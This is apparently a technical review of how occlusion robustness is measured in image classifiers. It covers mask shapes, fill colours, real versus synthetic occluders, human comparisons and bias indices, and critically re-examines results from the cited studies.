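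The effect of the overlapping patches is harder to judge. In the 20 × 20 box that holds the digit, 256 of the 400 pixels fall in at least two patches, and 64 fall in all four. The group erased pixels before cutting the patches, so an erased pixel is missing from every patch that covers it. But each surviving pixel in the overlap reaches the neurons at two or four different positions, which gives the classifier several partly independent measurements of the same stroke. The ten presentations also average out the spikes' randomness, a source of error that the convolutional networks don't have.

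The first-layer experiment partly controls for depth. LeNet 5's first layer with a linear readout scored 98.10 per cent on intact digits and the spiking network scored 98.08, so one can compare their curves without correcting for clean accuracy. VGG13's first layer is more informative, because Larisch and colleagues describe its curve as similar to the spiking network's. If one layer of ordinary 3 × 3 kernels gives a similar curve, that degree of robustness requires neither spikes nor inhibition, although inhibition clearly helps this spiking network.

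*ConwayNet* (2026) reports the reverse experiment, adding inhibition to several conventional network architectures. The inhibition rule is inspired by Conway's Game of Life, in which a cell's next state depends on how many of its neighbours are active. Inhibition affected robustness most where it acted on sparse activity, meaning mostly inactive units or blank pixels. MNIST digits are sparse in this sense, so inhibition may look more useful on them than it would on photographs.

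### Newer spiking and predictive-coding networks

Recent studies of spiking networks mostly test damage other than occlusion, or don't include a conventional network. *Burst Spiking Neural Networks* (2026) is better controlled, because it includes a conventional network trained under the same conditions. Its spiking network did better on CIFAR-10-C, which adds damage such as noise and blur to CIFAR-10 images but does not test erasure. *Fractional-order Spiking Neural Network* (2025) hides part of the input with square blocks of different sizes at the centre, but compares only spiking networks. Das, G.K. and Gupta (2026), in *Biological Intuition on Digital Hardware*, report over 83 per cent accuracy on partly occluded MNIST digits for a one-layer spiking design that scores about 89 per cent on intact ones. They don't give the size of the occlusion or test another network on the occluded digits.

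The closest successor to the 2015 and 2019 experiments uses predictive coding. Oliviers, Tang and Bogacz (2025), in *Bidirectional predictive coding*, removed random pixels from MNIST and from Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing, at erasure levels from 10 to 90 per cent of the whole image. In their network, each layer's activity xₗ has to agree with predictions from the layer above and the layer below. The network adjusts its activities step by step to reduce the total disagreement:

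E = (a/2) Σ‖xₗ − W f(xₗ₊₁)‖² + (b/2) Σ‖xₗ − V f(xₗ₋₁)‖²

The weights W carry predictions down towards the image, the weights V carry them up towards the label, f is a non-linear function, and a and b set the balance between the two directions. For an intact image, the experimenters hold every pixel fixed. For a damaged one, they fix only the remaining pixels, and the missing ones move towards the values that the upper layers predict. An erased pixel counted as evidence against the correct digit in the 2015 predictive-coding network, but it doesn't in this one, because this network can fill it in.

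On MNIST, this network scored 98.10 per cent on intact digits, slightly below the 98.48 per cent of a conventional network with the same layer sizes. It remained highly accurate with up to 80 per cent of the pixels missing, while the conventional network's accuracy dropped sharply once more than 50 per cent were missing. A version with only downward predictions was also fairly robust to missing pixels, but scored only 83.48 per cent on intact digits.

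The filling-in probably explains much of the difference, but the comparison gives the bidirectional network an advantage. Its procedure uses the mask, because the experimenters have to specify which pixels can change. The conventional network receives zeros in those positions, with no indication that they are missing. Pixel values run from −1 to 1, so zero is a mid-grey that is uncommon in MNIST, and the conventional network's input therefore also contains unfamiliar grey dots. Oliviers and colleagues could separate these effects by holding the missing pixels at zero in their own network and by giving the conventional network the mask as an extra input. Their method is also slow, taking 600,000 update steps for damaged images compared with 100 for intact ones.

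### Digits hidden by other digits

*The Neuromorphic Supremacy* (Tsybina, Tyukin and colleagues, 2026) makes a bold claim for brain-inspired robustness. It puts a spiking layer in front of an ordinary classifier, either a convolutional network or a small vision transformer. The layer has 81 × 81 excitatory neurons, 40 × 40 inhibitory neurons and 20 × 20 simulated astrocytes, which are non-neuronal brain cells that can influence connections between neurons. Each astrocyte covers a block of 25 excitatory neurons. When enough of these neurons fire together, the astrocyte's calcium level rises over seconds and temporarily strengthens the excitatory connections in that block. This amplifies coherent patterns like those the layer has learned, but not isolated activity. The layer's firing rates form a new 28 × 28 image, which goes to the classifier.

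The occlusion test uses black-and-white MNIST digits. The experimenters shrink another test digit, place it in a random corner and add it to the target:

combined pixel = min(original pixel + occluder pixel, 1)

This occlusion only adds lit pixels and erases none, so the test measures resistance to distraction rather than tolerance of lost information. The occluder's size is also ambiguous, because the methods section gives it as a percentage of the target's size, while the figures give it as a percentage of the area. If the percentage refers to side length, a "50 per cent" occluder covers only a quarter of the image.

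At 50 per cent occlusion, the transformer scored 68 per cent alone, 74 per cent with the standard astrocyte layer and 87 per cent with a "situation-based" version. For all three results, the group had randomly shrunk the training digits to between 10 and 100 per cent of their original size and moved them around. The convolutional network scored 55 per cent alone, 72 per cent with the standard layer and 87 per cent with the situation-based one.

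The 87 per cent figures come from an easier problem, though. The situation-based layer learned from 250 images of five digit classes, and Tsybina and colleagues tested it only on the 1,250 images from those classes. The other models were tested on 2,500 images from all ten. A layer that amplifies the five digits it learned has an advantage when the right answer is always one of them, and it might well lower accuracy on the other five. Testing the transformer alone on the same 1,250 images would show how much of the 19-point gap comes from the layer.

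The comparison between 68 and 74 per cent is fairer, because both models were tested on all ten classes. But the training condition mattered more than the standard layer. When the group shrank training digits to no less than 40 per cent of their size, the transformer alone rose to 77 per cent, and with a minimum of 65 per cent it reached 82 per cent. This is likely because a classifier trained on tiny digits learns to treat a small digit in a corner as a possible target, and the occluder looks like one. The convolutional network didn't benefit in the same way, scoring 54 per cent with the 40 per cent minimum.

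The standard layer's 17-point gain for the convolutional network is therefore the strongest evidence in the occlusion test. Conventional image filters, such as one that smooths an image while preserving edges, gave no meaningful gain, but they contain no information about digits. A better control would be a conventional denoising network trained on the same 7,500 images. If it matched the astrocyte layer, the benefit would come from learning what digits look like, not from spikes or astrocytes.

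## Which pixels are removed: scattered, connected, important or realistic

In the stripe tests on handwritten digits, ten-pixel stripes hurt classification far more than one-pixel stripes, although both covered about half the image. The difficulty of a test therefore depends on the erasure level, the size and position of the mask's holes, and the area used to calculate the percentage erased.

### Choosing a mask

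The finest masks remove single pixels at random. Coarser ones remove snow-like specks, rain-like streaks, bars or squares, and the coarsest remove one large block. With some patterns, the experimenter can vary coverage and coarseness separately. Coutinho and colleagues used stripes of width w separated by gaps of width s, which covered a fraction w ÷ (w + s) of the image, and measured accuracy for each combination of w and s.

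The position of the erased pixels also matters. *Classification of Occluded Objects using Fast Recurrent Processing* (Yilmaz, 2015), an early test on photographs, replaced the centre of every CIFAR-10 test image with a block of zeros covering 11, 25, 33 or 50 per cent of the image. The network pooled the outputs of a single convolutional layer within each quarter of the image and passed the results to a linear classifier. It was trained on intact images, and its accuracy fell to chance (10 per cent) when the block covered half the image. Yilmaz chose the centre to make the test as hard as possible. A central block disturbs all four quarters, whereas a small block in one corner disturbs only one.

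The object is also usually in the centre. Suppose it fills the central 24 × 24 pixels of a 32 × 32 image. The table shows how much of the object each mask removes.

| Mask | 11% of image erased | 25% of image erased | 50% of image erased |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random pixels | 11% of object | 25% of object | 50% of object |
| Central square | 20% | 44% | 89% |
| Square in one corner | 8% | 25% | 60% |
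| Strip from the left edge | 0% | 17% | 50% |

If Yilmaz's block was square, it would have hidden nearly nine tenths of such an object at the highest occlusion level. The fall to chance would then be much less surprising than it seems when the occlusion is described as "half the image".

Erasing a share of the object avoids this problem, but the experimenter needs the object's outline in every image. The bounding box, the smallest upright rectangle around the object, is easier to obtain, but erasing a share of the box is less exact. If a round object fills a square box, a central square with half the box's area lies entirely within the object and hides 64 per cent of it.

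Coarse masks also damage some images much more than others at the same erasure level. Suppose an object covers 30 cells of a 10 × 10 grid. Erasing 20 random cells removes 20 per cent of the object on average, with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points. Erasing 20 per cent of the individual pixels in a 224 × 224 image reduces that standard deviation to about 0.3 points. If a model failed abruptly once a fifth of the object was gone, its accuracy would drop sharply near 20 per cent erasure with random pixels, but gradually with random cells.

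The experimenter must also decide whether to nest the masks, so that each level keeps the pixels already erased and adds more, or to draw a fresh mask at each level. If the nested masks come from one random ordering of the pixels, each level on its own is still an ordinary random mask, so both designs have the same expected curve, but fresh masks make the measured curve noisier. For example, suppose there are 540 test images, and the model labels each one correctly under half of all possible masks. With fresh masks, chance alone gives each point on the curve a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points, and the difference between neighbouring points a standard deviation of about 3, so the curve can rise where it should fall. Nested masks share most of their holes from one level to the next, so much of this noise cancels. However, an unlucky early hole affects the rest of that image's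 results.

Finally, the experimenter can remove pixels in order of importance. PatchDrop, the test by Naseer and colleagues that sets whole patches to zero, has versions that drop the most or least important patches first. But a model has to rank the patches. If each model ranks its own, the masks differ between models, and if one model ranks them for all, the test especially targets that model's weaknesses.

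Removing pixels found by a search for the most damaging ones can harm a classifier's performance much more than removing pixels at random. Lu (2023), in *Understanding the Robustness of Vision Models and Humans to Occlusion-Based Corruptions*, used two search methods and found that hiding fewer than 10 per cent of an image's pixels was enough to fool classifiers. A curve from random masks estimates average damage, so a model can do well on it and still perform very badly in the worst case.

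### Five grey occluders on the same vehicles

Van Woerden and colleagues compared five masks on one set of images, using the same mid-grey fill for each. They collected about 50 pictures for each of 18 classes of military vehicle, such as the T-72 tank and the Boxer personnel carrier. They set some aside for training and validation, which left about 30 per class for testing, or roughly 540 in total. CLIP labels a picture by finding the class name that best matches it, so most of the models needed no training on the vehicles. Random guessing would be correct 5.6 per cent of the time.

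With each mask, the group erased exact shares of the whole image:

- **Snow:** round specks 1 to 3 pixels across.
- **Rain:** near-vertical streaks, tilted by up to 5 degrees.
- **Slide:** a grey area that advances from the left edge.
- **Bars:** six evenly spaced vertical bars that widen.
- **Grid:** random cells of a 10 × 10 grid, each about 22 pixels wide in a 224-pixel image.

The table gives each curve's NAUC, which is roughly the mean accuracy over all erasure levels divided by clean accuracy. RN50x4 is convolutional and the other four are vision transformers. The number after "B/" is the patch width in pixels. PE-Core-L (320 million parameters) and PE-Core-G (1.88 billion) belong to a newer family with better training data.

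| Model | Clean accuracy | Snow | Rain | Grid | Bars | Slide |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP RN50x4 | 34.8% | 38.2% | 32.6% | 48.9% | 50.0% | 72.2% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 31.0% | 50.2% | 45.9% | 57.5% | 60.6% | 75.0% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 34.8% | 60.0% | 54.7% | 64.5% | 54.5% | 74.8% |
| PE-Core-L | 81.0% | 60.4% | 62.2% | 76.7% | 81.1% | 78.8% |
| PE-Core-G | 88.5% | 71.4% | 69.3% | 80.1% | 83.7% | 78.6% |

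For PE-Core-L, NAUC averages about 61 per cent under snow and rain, and 79 per cent under the other three masks. The difference is largest at high erasure levels. With around 80 per cent of the image erased, the model loses 21.6 percentage points of accuracy under bars and 60.2 under rain.

Van Woerden and colleagues conclude that scattered occlusion is harder than connected occlusion, but they classify the grid inconsistently. They list it as scattered when describing the masks, but count it as connected in their results tables and the 79 per cent average. Counting it as scattered would change the two averages to 66 and 80 per cent. They also write that NAUC was higher for connected occlusion in all their experiments, but ViT-B/16 scored lower under bars than under snow or rain.

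The choice of mask also changes how much architecture appears to matter. RN50x4 and ViT-B/16 are similar in size and have the same clean accuracy, but they are 2.6 points apart under the slide and 21.8 points apart under snow. Their mean accuracy over the curve differs by about 1 percentage point under the slide and about 8 under snow. The group ran each evaluation once, on a few hundred images, so the difference under the slide could be chance, but the difference under snow is too large for that.

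Of the two older transformers, ViT-B/16 scores 9.8 points higher than ViT-B/32 under snow but 6.1 points lower under bars. The gap under bars comes from dividing by clean accuracy, because the two models' mean accuracies there are almost identical, at 19.0 and 18.8 per cent.

### Why fine specks can do more damage than large blocks

One possible explanation is that the slide starts at the edge of the picture, where there is often no vehicle, whereas snow starts covering the vehicle immediately. But the slide also hides the whole vehicle before it reaches the far edge, and for a centred vehicle the two effects offset each other. Suppose the vehicle takes up a share w of the picture's width, and accuracy depends only on how much of the vehicle is hidden. Then

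NAUC(slide) = (1 − w)/2 + w × NAUC(snow) + (1 − w)/2 × c/A0

The three terms cover the levels at which the slide hides none, part and all of the vehicle. With PE-Core-L's figures, this predicts a slide NAUC between 53 and 60 per cent, depending on w. The measured value is 78.8 per cent, so the amount of vehicle removed can't explain the difference.

The size of the holes is a better explanation, at least for transformers. In a vision transformer with 16 × 16 patches, each token starts from 256 pixels. If each pixel disappears independently with probability 20 per cent, the chance that a patch survives intact is

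0.8²⁵⁶ ≈ 1.6 × 10⁻²⁵

Erasing 20 per cent of the pixels at scattered positions damages effectively every patch, so effectively every token is abnormal. Erasing 20 per cent of whole patches instead leaves about 157 of the 196 patches in a 224 × 224 image untouched, and their tokens start out exactly as they would for the clean image.

The conclusion also holds for real specks, which are larger than a pixel. If randomly placed 3 × 3 specks cover 20 per cent of the image, a 16 × 16 patch has a probability of about 0.0003 of staying intact, or one intact patch in every 16 images. Random grid cells 22 pixels wide leave more than half the patches intact. This fits the grid results, where PE-Core-L and PE-Core-G handle cells scattered all over the image about as well as the slide. For these models, the size of the holes seems to matter more than whether they are scattered.

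Maps of the image regions that most influenced ViT-B/16 are consistent with this. When rain covered 20 per cent of the image, these regions had already begun to spread from the vehicle into the background, and at 70 per cent most of them lay outside the vehicle. Under the slide, they stayed on the visible part of the vehicle.

The number of intact patches doesn't fully explain these results, though. Under fine snow, ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32 both have almost no intact patches, yet their NAUCs are 60.0 and 50.2 per cent. Damaged patches must therefore still contain useful evidence. RN50x4, which doesn't divide the image into such patches, does worse than either. A convolutional network has a similar problem, since a 3 × 3 kernel keeps all nine of its pixels only 13 per cent of the time at this level, but that calculation doesn't explain why it does worse. A later section discusses the reasons.

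### Why scattered loss is easier on digits

On handwritten digits the order is reversed. The blog post *How occlusion structure breaks CNN digit recognition* tests a small convolutional network on Moving MNIST, a set of videos in which digits drift across a larger canvas. The network was trained on clean frames, and its predictions were combined over several frames of each masked video. The masks were independent random pixels, clusters generated by Conway's Game of Life, a few large triangles, and smooth blobs.

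When the patterns covered equal shares of the image, the network was most robust to random pixels, less robust to the Game of Life clusters, and least robust to the triangles and blobs. The triangles and blobs also worsened its probability estimates the most, making its confidence a less reliable guide to whether it was right. This matters to anyone who plans to discard low-confidence labels.

One reason for the disagreement is that a digit consists of a few thin strokes, and losing one can turn an 8 into a 3. Removing random pixels leaves fragments of every stroke, so the digit remains recognisable. A photograph of a tank, by contrast, has many separate clues, and hiding its left half still leaves the tracks, gun or turret visible on the right.

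The effect of erasing pixels also depends on the fill colour. Pixels erased to black in white-on-black digits look like ordinary background, whereas grey specks on a photograph add thousands of small edges.

The scattered masks in the two cases also differ quite a lot in scale. One pixel of a 28-pixel-wide digit spans the same share of the width as 8 pixels of a 224-pixel-wide photograph, so even the finest possible mask on MNIST has larger holes, relative to the image, than the snow in the CLIP study. The ten-pixel stripes in the digit test correspond to stripes 80 pixels wide on the photograph.

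Lu varied coverage and coarseness, from large chunks to pepper noise, and found that pretrained models were least accurate at medium coarseness and more accurate at both extremes. People showed much the same pattern. This could reconcile the two sets of results. The digit tests may run from fine holes to the size at which accuracy is lowest, and the vehicle tests from somewhere near that size to large holes. That size probably depends on the model and on the size of the object's features, so this explanation remains a guess until someone varies only hole size on both kinds of image with the same model.

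### Real occluders and synthetic substitutes

Chandler and Mingolla (2016), in *Mitigation of Effects of Occlusion on Object Recognition with Deep Neural Networks*, attribute the shortage of occluded objects in ImageNet to how people choose which views to photograph. Researchers therefore paste in synthetic occluders and hope the results also hold for real occlusion.

Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness of Object Recognition under Extreme Occlusion in Humans and Computational Models*, doubted that plain masks were a good substitute for real objects. A cat in front of a car can activate units that respond to fur, but a plain rectangle has no such texture. A network that recognizes a car behind a rectangle could therefore still fail to recognize it behind a cat.

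Kassaw and colleagues tested the substitution directly in *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion in Visual Recognition*. They built a dataset called Image Recognition Under Occlusion (IRUO) by cropping single objects from videos in which things pass in front of one another. It has 23 classes and about 88,000 images at three levels of occlusion: none, up to 50 per cent of the object, and more than 50 per cent. They also pasted five kinds of occluder onto the unoccluded images: white boxes, black boxes, boxes of random noise, boxes with a zebra print, and objects cut from other photographs. They compared 14 combinations of model and training method. They fine-tuned on unoccluded images, though one method, Deep Feature Augmentation, also used pasted objects.

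Kassaw and colleagues used the Friedman test to check whether the models ranked similarly under the six types of occlusion. The test's statistic, Q, is larger when the rankings agree more. For six rankings of 14 models, its maximum is 6 × 13 = 78. Q was 71.0 at the lower occlusion level and 65.5 at the higher one, far more than random rankings would produce. They conclude that synthetic occlusion is a reasonable substitute for real occlusion when ranking models.

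That result is strong, but the alternative it was compared with is weak. The 14 entries ranged from CompositionalNet, a network designed for occlusion that did poorly here even on clear images, to Swin, a recent type of vision transformer, and almost any test would put these two in the same order. Five of the six judges were also synthetic, so Q mostly measures how well the synthetic types agree with one another.

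A more direct check is to compare the rankings in the paper's table using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated. When more than half of the object is hidden, the models' ranking under real occlusion has a correlation of 0.95 with their ranking under black boxes but only 0.63 with their ranking under zebra boxes. Ranking the models by clean accuracy, meaning accuracy on images without occlusion, gives 0.93. When up to half of the object is hidden, clean accuracy gives 0.98 and the best synthetic occluder gives 0.88. For these models, the synthetic tests added little to what a researcher could have predicted from clean accuracy.

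The accuracies differ more than the ranks. This table shows results for four of the models when more than half of the object is hidden. DeiT is a vision transformer with an improved training method.

| Model | No occlusion | Real | Black boxes | Zebra boxes | Pasted objects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 79.3% | 46.8% | 54.0% | 40.5% | 41.3% |
| ViT | 80.0% | 47.7% | 25.8% | 15.6% | 35.4% |
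| DeiT | 86.2% | 57.4% | 74.8% | 35.9% | 73.1% |
| Swin | 89.1% | 59.4% | 78.5% | 76.2% | 69.8% |

Real occlusion lowered the accuracy of all 14 entries by similar amounts, between 29 and 35 percentage points, while black boxes lowered it by between 10 and 54. Swin led ResNet-50 by 10 points on clear images, 13 under real occlusion and 25 under black boxes. ViT and ResNet-50 were almost level under real occlusion but 28 points apart under black boxes. Kassaw and colleagues say that ranks changed by only one or two places, but with up to half of the object hidden, ViT was eighth under real occlusion and last under all five synthetic types.

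Some of the extra loss under real occlusion may have other causes. Experimenters can add a black box to the same clear picture, but an object behind a real occluder comes from a different video frame, which may also be more crowded or blurred. The "more than 50 per cent" level is also broad, so real occluders may have hidden more of the object than synthetic ones did.

Agreement in ranking therefore justifies using boxes to choose between models with very different accuracies, but not to predict how much accuracy a model will lose, measure the gap between two architectures, or separate close competitors. Kassaw and colleagues also compared only solid shapes, so their result doesn't cover scattered pixels. In the CLIP study, the gap between a convolutional network and a transformer grew from 2.6 to 21.8 points when the pattern changed from a solid block to fine specks.

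Training on artificial occluders can further weaken the link between a model's score on them and its robustness to natural occlusion. *Exposure to naturalistic occlusion promotes generalized, human-like robustness in deep neural networks* (2026) reports that networks trained with geometric occluders remained vulnerable to natural ones, and concludes that common artificial occluders are unsuitable for judging real-world robustness. This doesn't necessarily contradict the IRUO ranking, since most of the IRUO models saw no synthetic occluders during fine-tuning.

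Realistic occluders are not always harder. In *Emergence of a Shared Canonical Object Frame from In-the-Wild Videos*, Fischer, Sundermeyer and colleagues (2026) tested one model with both kinds. The model estimates which way an object is facing. Its accuracy, the share of estimates within 30 degrees of the truth, was 79.8 per cent without occlusion.

| Occlusion | Black rectangle (share of bounding box) | Realistic occluders (share of object) |
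| --- | --- | --- |
| Moderate | 74.8% at 40% | 79.5% at 20–40% |
| About half | 70.8% at 50% | 75.4% at 40–60% |
| Heavy | 44.0% at 70% | 63.0% at 60–80% |

Both curves stay fairly flat until about half is covered, but then the curve for the rectangle falls much faster. The different denominators could explain part of the difference, because a rectangle inside the box can hide a larger share of the object than of the box. The occluders also differ in shape. Fischer and colleagues also trained the model with random patches hidden, so its results may not carry over to models trained only on clear images.

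### People, models and see-through occluders

For their human benchmark, Kassaw and colleagues asked 20 people to label 200 images each from a pool of 552 IRUO images, some clear and some with real occlusion. They excluded the two people who did worst compared with others who saw the same images. The best model was Swin trained with Mixup, which blends pairs of training images.

| | No occlusion | Up to 50% of object hidden | More than 50% of object hidden |
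| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 94.7% | 86.2% | 80.0% |
| Swin with Mixup | 94.0% | 83.7% | 77.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 69.6% | 58.7% |

People beat the best model by 2.5 and 2.8 points on the occluded images (the paper's text gives 3 and 3.5, but its table doesn't support those figures). Each level has only 184 images, so gaps this small could easily be due to chance. The 2019 study by Zhu and colleagues found that people did much better than every network it tested on heavily occluded vehicles, but those were older networks, such as VGG, and the test covered five classes.

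Tousi, Shayanfar and Mur (2025) found that models trained on both images and text did better than people on heavily occluded photographs. The performance of most models trained only on images dropped steeply, and when wrong, they tended to choose particular categories regardless of the picture. People had to categorise the objects rapidly, so the results may underestimate how well people could do with more time.

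The near tie in IRUO doesn't extend to every kind of occluder. Kassaw and colleagues suspected that models would struggle with diffuse occlusion, where the object is visible through many small gaps, as behind a fence or leaves. They define diffuseness as the average share of an occluding pixel's neighbours that are not occluders. A chequerboard of squares s pixels wide has a diffuseness of 1/s, counting four neighbours per pixel. Diffuseness therefore falls from 1 for single-pixel squares to about 0.06 for squares 16 pixels wide, while coverage stays at 50 per cent.

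One experiment compared solid grey boxes with grey grids and slanted lines, at up to 70–90 per cent coverage. Under heavy occlusion, Swin's accuracy was close to that of humans with boxes, but further below it with the two line patterns. Kassaw and colleagues put the difference between boxes and lines at about 9 points at the highest level of occlusion.

The other experiment used a regular pattern of squares, from 1 to 16 pixels wide, at 25, 50 and 75 per cent coverage. Swin did clearly worse than people when the squares were 4 pixels wide or smaller, but there was little difference at 16 pixels. Because only the size of the squares changed at each coverage level, this is better evidence for the effect of fine holes than the comparison of snow with a sliding block.

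Kassaw and colleagues suggest that small occluders contaminate many patches, whereas large ones tend to cover whole patches, which the model can ignore. But Swin's patches are typically 4 × 4 pixels, so if the squares were aligned with the patches, 4-pixel squares at 50 per cent coverage would leave half the patches intact, just as 16-pixel squares would. Either the squares were not aligned with the patches, or damage to individual patches is only part of the problem.

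Both experiments collected little human data. Five people labelled 50 images each, and the 250 labels in the first experiment covered three patterns at four levels of occlusion. If the labels were spread evenly, each human accuracy is based on about 21 labels and has a standard error of roughly 10 points, about as large as the reported 9-point effect. The trend across sizes and patterns is more convincing than any single gap. The choice of synthetic patterns is also based on the earlier rank test, which included no diffuse occluders and compared models only with one another, not with people.

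In later work, the same lead author treats the weakness as real and tries to repair it. *Visual Recognition Models for Scenes of Partial Object Occlusion* (Kassaw, 2025) adds a small component in front of a vision transformer to filter out diffuse occluders. The combined model classified images with these occluders more accurately than the unmodified transformer.

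## What is written in place of the erased pixels

The grey specks in the vehicle test and the black stripes in the digit test differed in colour as well as shape, and the colour alone can change which model looks more robust. Every pixel in an image must have a value, so every experimenter has to choose what replaces the erased ones, and each common choice has its own side effects.

| Fill | What goes into the erased positions | Side effect |
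| --- | --- | --- |
| Black or white | The lowest or highest value | Strong edges against most backgrounds |
| Mid-grey or dataset mean | A middling colour | Weaker edges, but still a visible shape |
| Noise | A random colour for every pixel | Fine texture that photographs rarely contain |
| Blur | A smoothed copy of the hidden region | Some of the object remains recognisable |
| Another image | Part of an unrelated picture | Pieces of other objects |
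| Natural texture | Leaves, smoke or rubble | Results may hold only for that texture |
| Inpainting | Plausible content from a generative model | The model may rebuild the object |

The effect is easiest to see in a linear classifier, whose score for a class is Σwᵢxᵢ + b, where xᵢ is the value of pixel i, wᵢ is its weight and b is a constant. If the experimenter overwrites some pixels with values vᵢ, the score changes by

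change = −Σwᵢxᵢ + Σwᵢvᵢ

with both sums running over the erased pixels. The first term is the lost evidence, and the second is the evidence that the fill adds. The second term disappears if every vᵢ is zero, which makes zero look like the natural choice. But zero can stand for different colours.

### Zero before and after normalisation

Before an image reaches most networks, the software normalises each colour channel by subtracting the channel's mean over the training images and dividing by its standard deviation. On a scale from 0 to 1, the usual ImageNet means are 0.485 for red, 0.456 for green and 0.406 for blue, and the standard deviations are 0.229, 0.224 and 0.225. A black pixel's red value therefore becomes (0 − 0.485) ÷ 0.229 = −2.12.

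| Colour before normalisation (0–255) | Red after | Green after | Blue after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black (0, 0, 0) | −2.12 | −2.04 | −1.80 |
| ImageNet mean (124, 116, 104) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mid-grey (127, 127, 127) | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.41 |
| White (255, 255, 255) | 2.25 | 2.43 | 2.64 |

Erased pixels are black if they are set to zero before normalisation, but have the mean colour, a brownish grey, if they are set to zero afterwards. Readers therefore can't tell which fill an experimenter used from the phrase "set to zero" alone. For example, *RandomErasing*, a function in the machine-learning library PyTorch, fills a random rectangle with zero by default. In the documentation's example it runs after normalisation, so the rectangle has the mean colour.

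The mean colour isn't neutral either. A deep network adds constants and applies non-linear functions in its layers, so an input of zero can still affect the output. The erased region also has a visible edge, since a mean-coloured square differs from a white sky by more than two standard deviations in every channel. Jain and colleagues tested a convolutional network with three other fills: the dataset mean, one random colour per image and a random colour for every pixel. They found much the same bias as with black. Blur produced less bias, but they could still roughly recognise images even when the whole image was blurred.

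If a fill carries no information, a network shown only that fill should give every class about the same score. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a convolutional network, which confidently predicted particular classes for most of the fills. The paper also measured how much 11 fills lowered the network's class scores, and how far the filled images lay from the nearest training image in the network's internal representation. Fills that lowered the scores more, and so removed more information, also tended to produce less familiar images.

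### Rectangles that look like trucks

Marcu and Prügel-Bennett tested whether real networks make the same mistake as the one in their imaginary example, which labels a cat as a truck because of a rectangle's edges. They examined CutOcclusion, a common test in which the experimenter pastes a rectangle over part of each test image and uses the raw accuracy as the robustness score. On most datasets, they trained an 18-layer convolutional network five times with each of four methods. The "basic" method uses ordinary images. The other three combine pairs of images: Mixup blends them, CutMix replaces a rectangle in one with the same region of the other, and FMix does this with irregular shapes.

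They defined the Data Interference (DI) index to measure whether a distortion pushes a network towards one particular class:

1. For each training run and each class, count how often the network wrongly predicts that class on the covered images, and subtract the same count for the intact images. Ignore decreases.
2. Express each increase as a proportion and scale it by the number of classes.
3. Find the class with the largest mean increase over all the runs.
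4. For each run, note that class's scaled increase, c, and its share, s, of the increases for all classes.
5. Multiply the averages: DI = (mean of s) × (mean of c).

Suppose two models classify 1,000 images as cats, ships or trucks, and are equally accurate when the images are intact. When a rectangle covers part of each image, both models make 300 more errors.

| | Extra "cat" errors | Extra "ship" errors | Extra "truck" errors | Truck share, s | Scaled truck increase, c |
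| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model X, run 1 | 20 | 40 | 240 | 0.80 | 3 × 0.24 = 0.72 |
| Model X, run 2 | 60 | 60 | 180 | 0.60 | 3 × 0.18 = 0.54 |
| Model Y, both runs | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0.33 | 3 × 0.10 = 0.30 |

Model X has an index of 0.70 × 0.63 = 0.44, and model Y has an index of 0.33 × 0.30 = 0.10. CutOcclusion gives them the same score because both lose 30 percentage points, but the rectangle shifts only model X's predictions towards trucks. The index is calculated for the same class in every run, so it would be lower if the rectangle had shifted model X's predictions towards trucks in one run and ships in the other.

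Marcu and Prügel-Bennett don't fully specify the scaling, so the example's values aren't comparable with theirs. They set no threshold for a high index, but for reference they give values of 0.10 when they assigned errors to classes at random and 0.09 for basic networks on images with mild noise.

The next table shows the index for black rectangles and for patterned ones cut from another dataset. For CIFAR-10 images, the patterned rectangles came from CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. For CIFAR-100 images, they came from CIFAR-10, and for Fashion-MNIST images, they came from MNIST digits.

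| Test images and fill | Basic | Mixup | FMix | CutMix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, black | 1.25 | 0.47 | 0.11 | 2.20 |
| CIFAR-10, patterned | 0.18 | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| CIFAR-100, black | 1.24 | 0.34 | 0.12 | 1.06 |
| CIFAR-100, patterned | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.90 | 1.25 |
| Fashion-MNIST, black | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Fashion-MNIST, patterned | 3.40 | 3.06 | 1.81 | 2.61 |

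On CIFAR-10, CutMix networks have the highest index with black rectangles and the lowest with patterned ones. This is probably because CutMix training pastes in pieces of other photographs, so the networks learn to cope with patterned rectangles but are not trained on black ones. On Fashion-MNIST, however, patterned rectangles raised the index for every method. Switching from black to patterned rectangles also changed accuracy, as measured by the CutOcclusion scores, by more than the margin of error.

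The size of the rectangles could also explain the black-rectangle results. Each rectangle was between 70 and 100 per cent of the image's size, although part of it could fall outside the frame, so many test images were almost entirely black. A network that gives every nearly black image the same label will have a high index even if the rectangle's edges do not affect its predictions.

A test with smaller rectangles avoids most of this problem. When patterned rectangles covered 30 per cent of each CIFAR-10 image, the basic networks still had an index of 1.67, compared with about 0.15 for CutMix and FMix. The basic networks' accuracy was 48 per cent, compared with 77 per cent for CutMix and 78 per cent for FMix. Some of that 30-point gap probably reflects real robustness, because CutMix and FMix also train networks to recognise partial objects.

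Marcu and Prügel-Bennett then checked whether the problem was specific to trucks, the class that gained the most errors on CIFAR-10. They deleted the truck class, retrained the networks on the other nine and covered the test images with patterned rectangles. The basic networks were now biased towards "ship", with an index of 1.11, compared with 0.16 for CutMix. Deleting the class that most resembles a rectangle evidently moves many of the errors to another class. They suggest this happens because straight edges are such basic features that some class will usually depend on them.

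They also tried to build a network that tolerates missing information but is sensitive to edges, by training it with only three fixed FMix shapes. With 30 per cent of each image covered, it scored 61 per cent, close to Mixup's 59 and far below ordinary FMix. They conclude that CutOcclusion is unfair to this network. But the network may have learned less about occlusion from three shapes than it would have from thousands. The evidence that it is robust comes from their own alternative measure, iOcclusion, which a later section explains.

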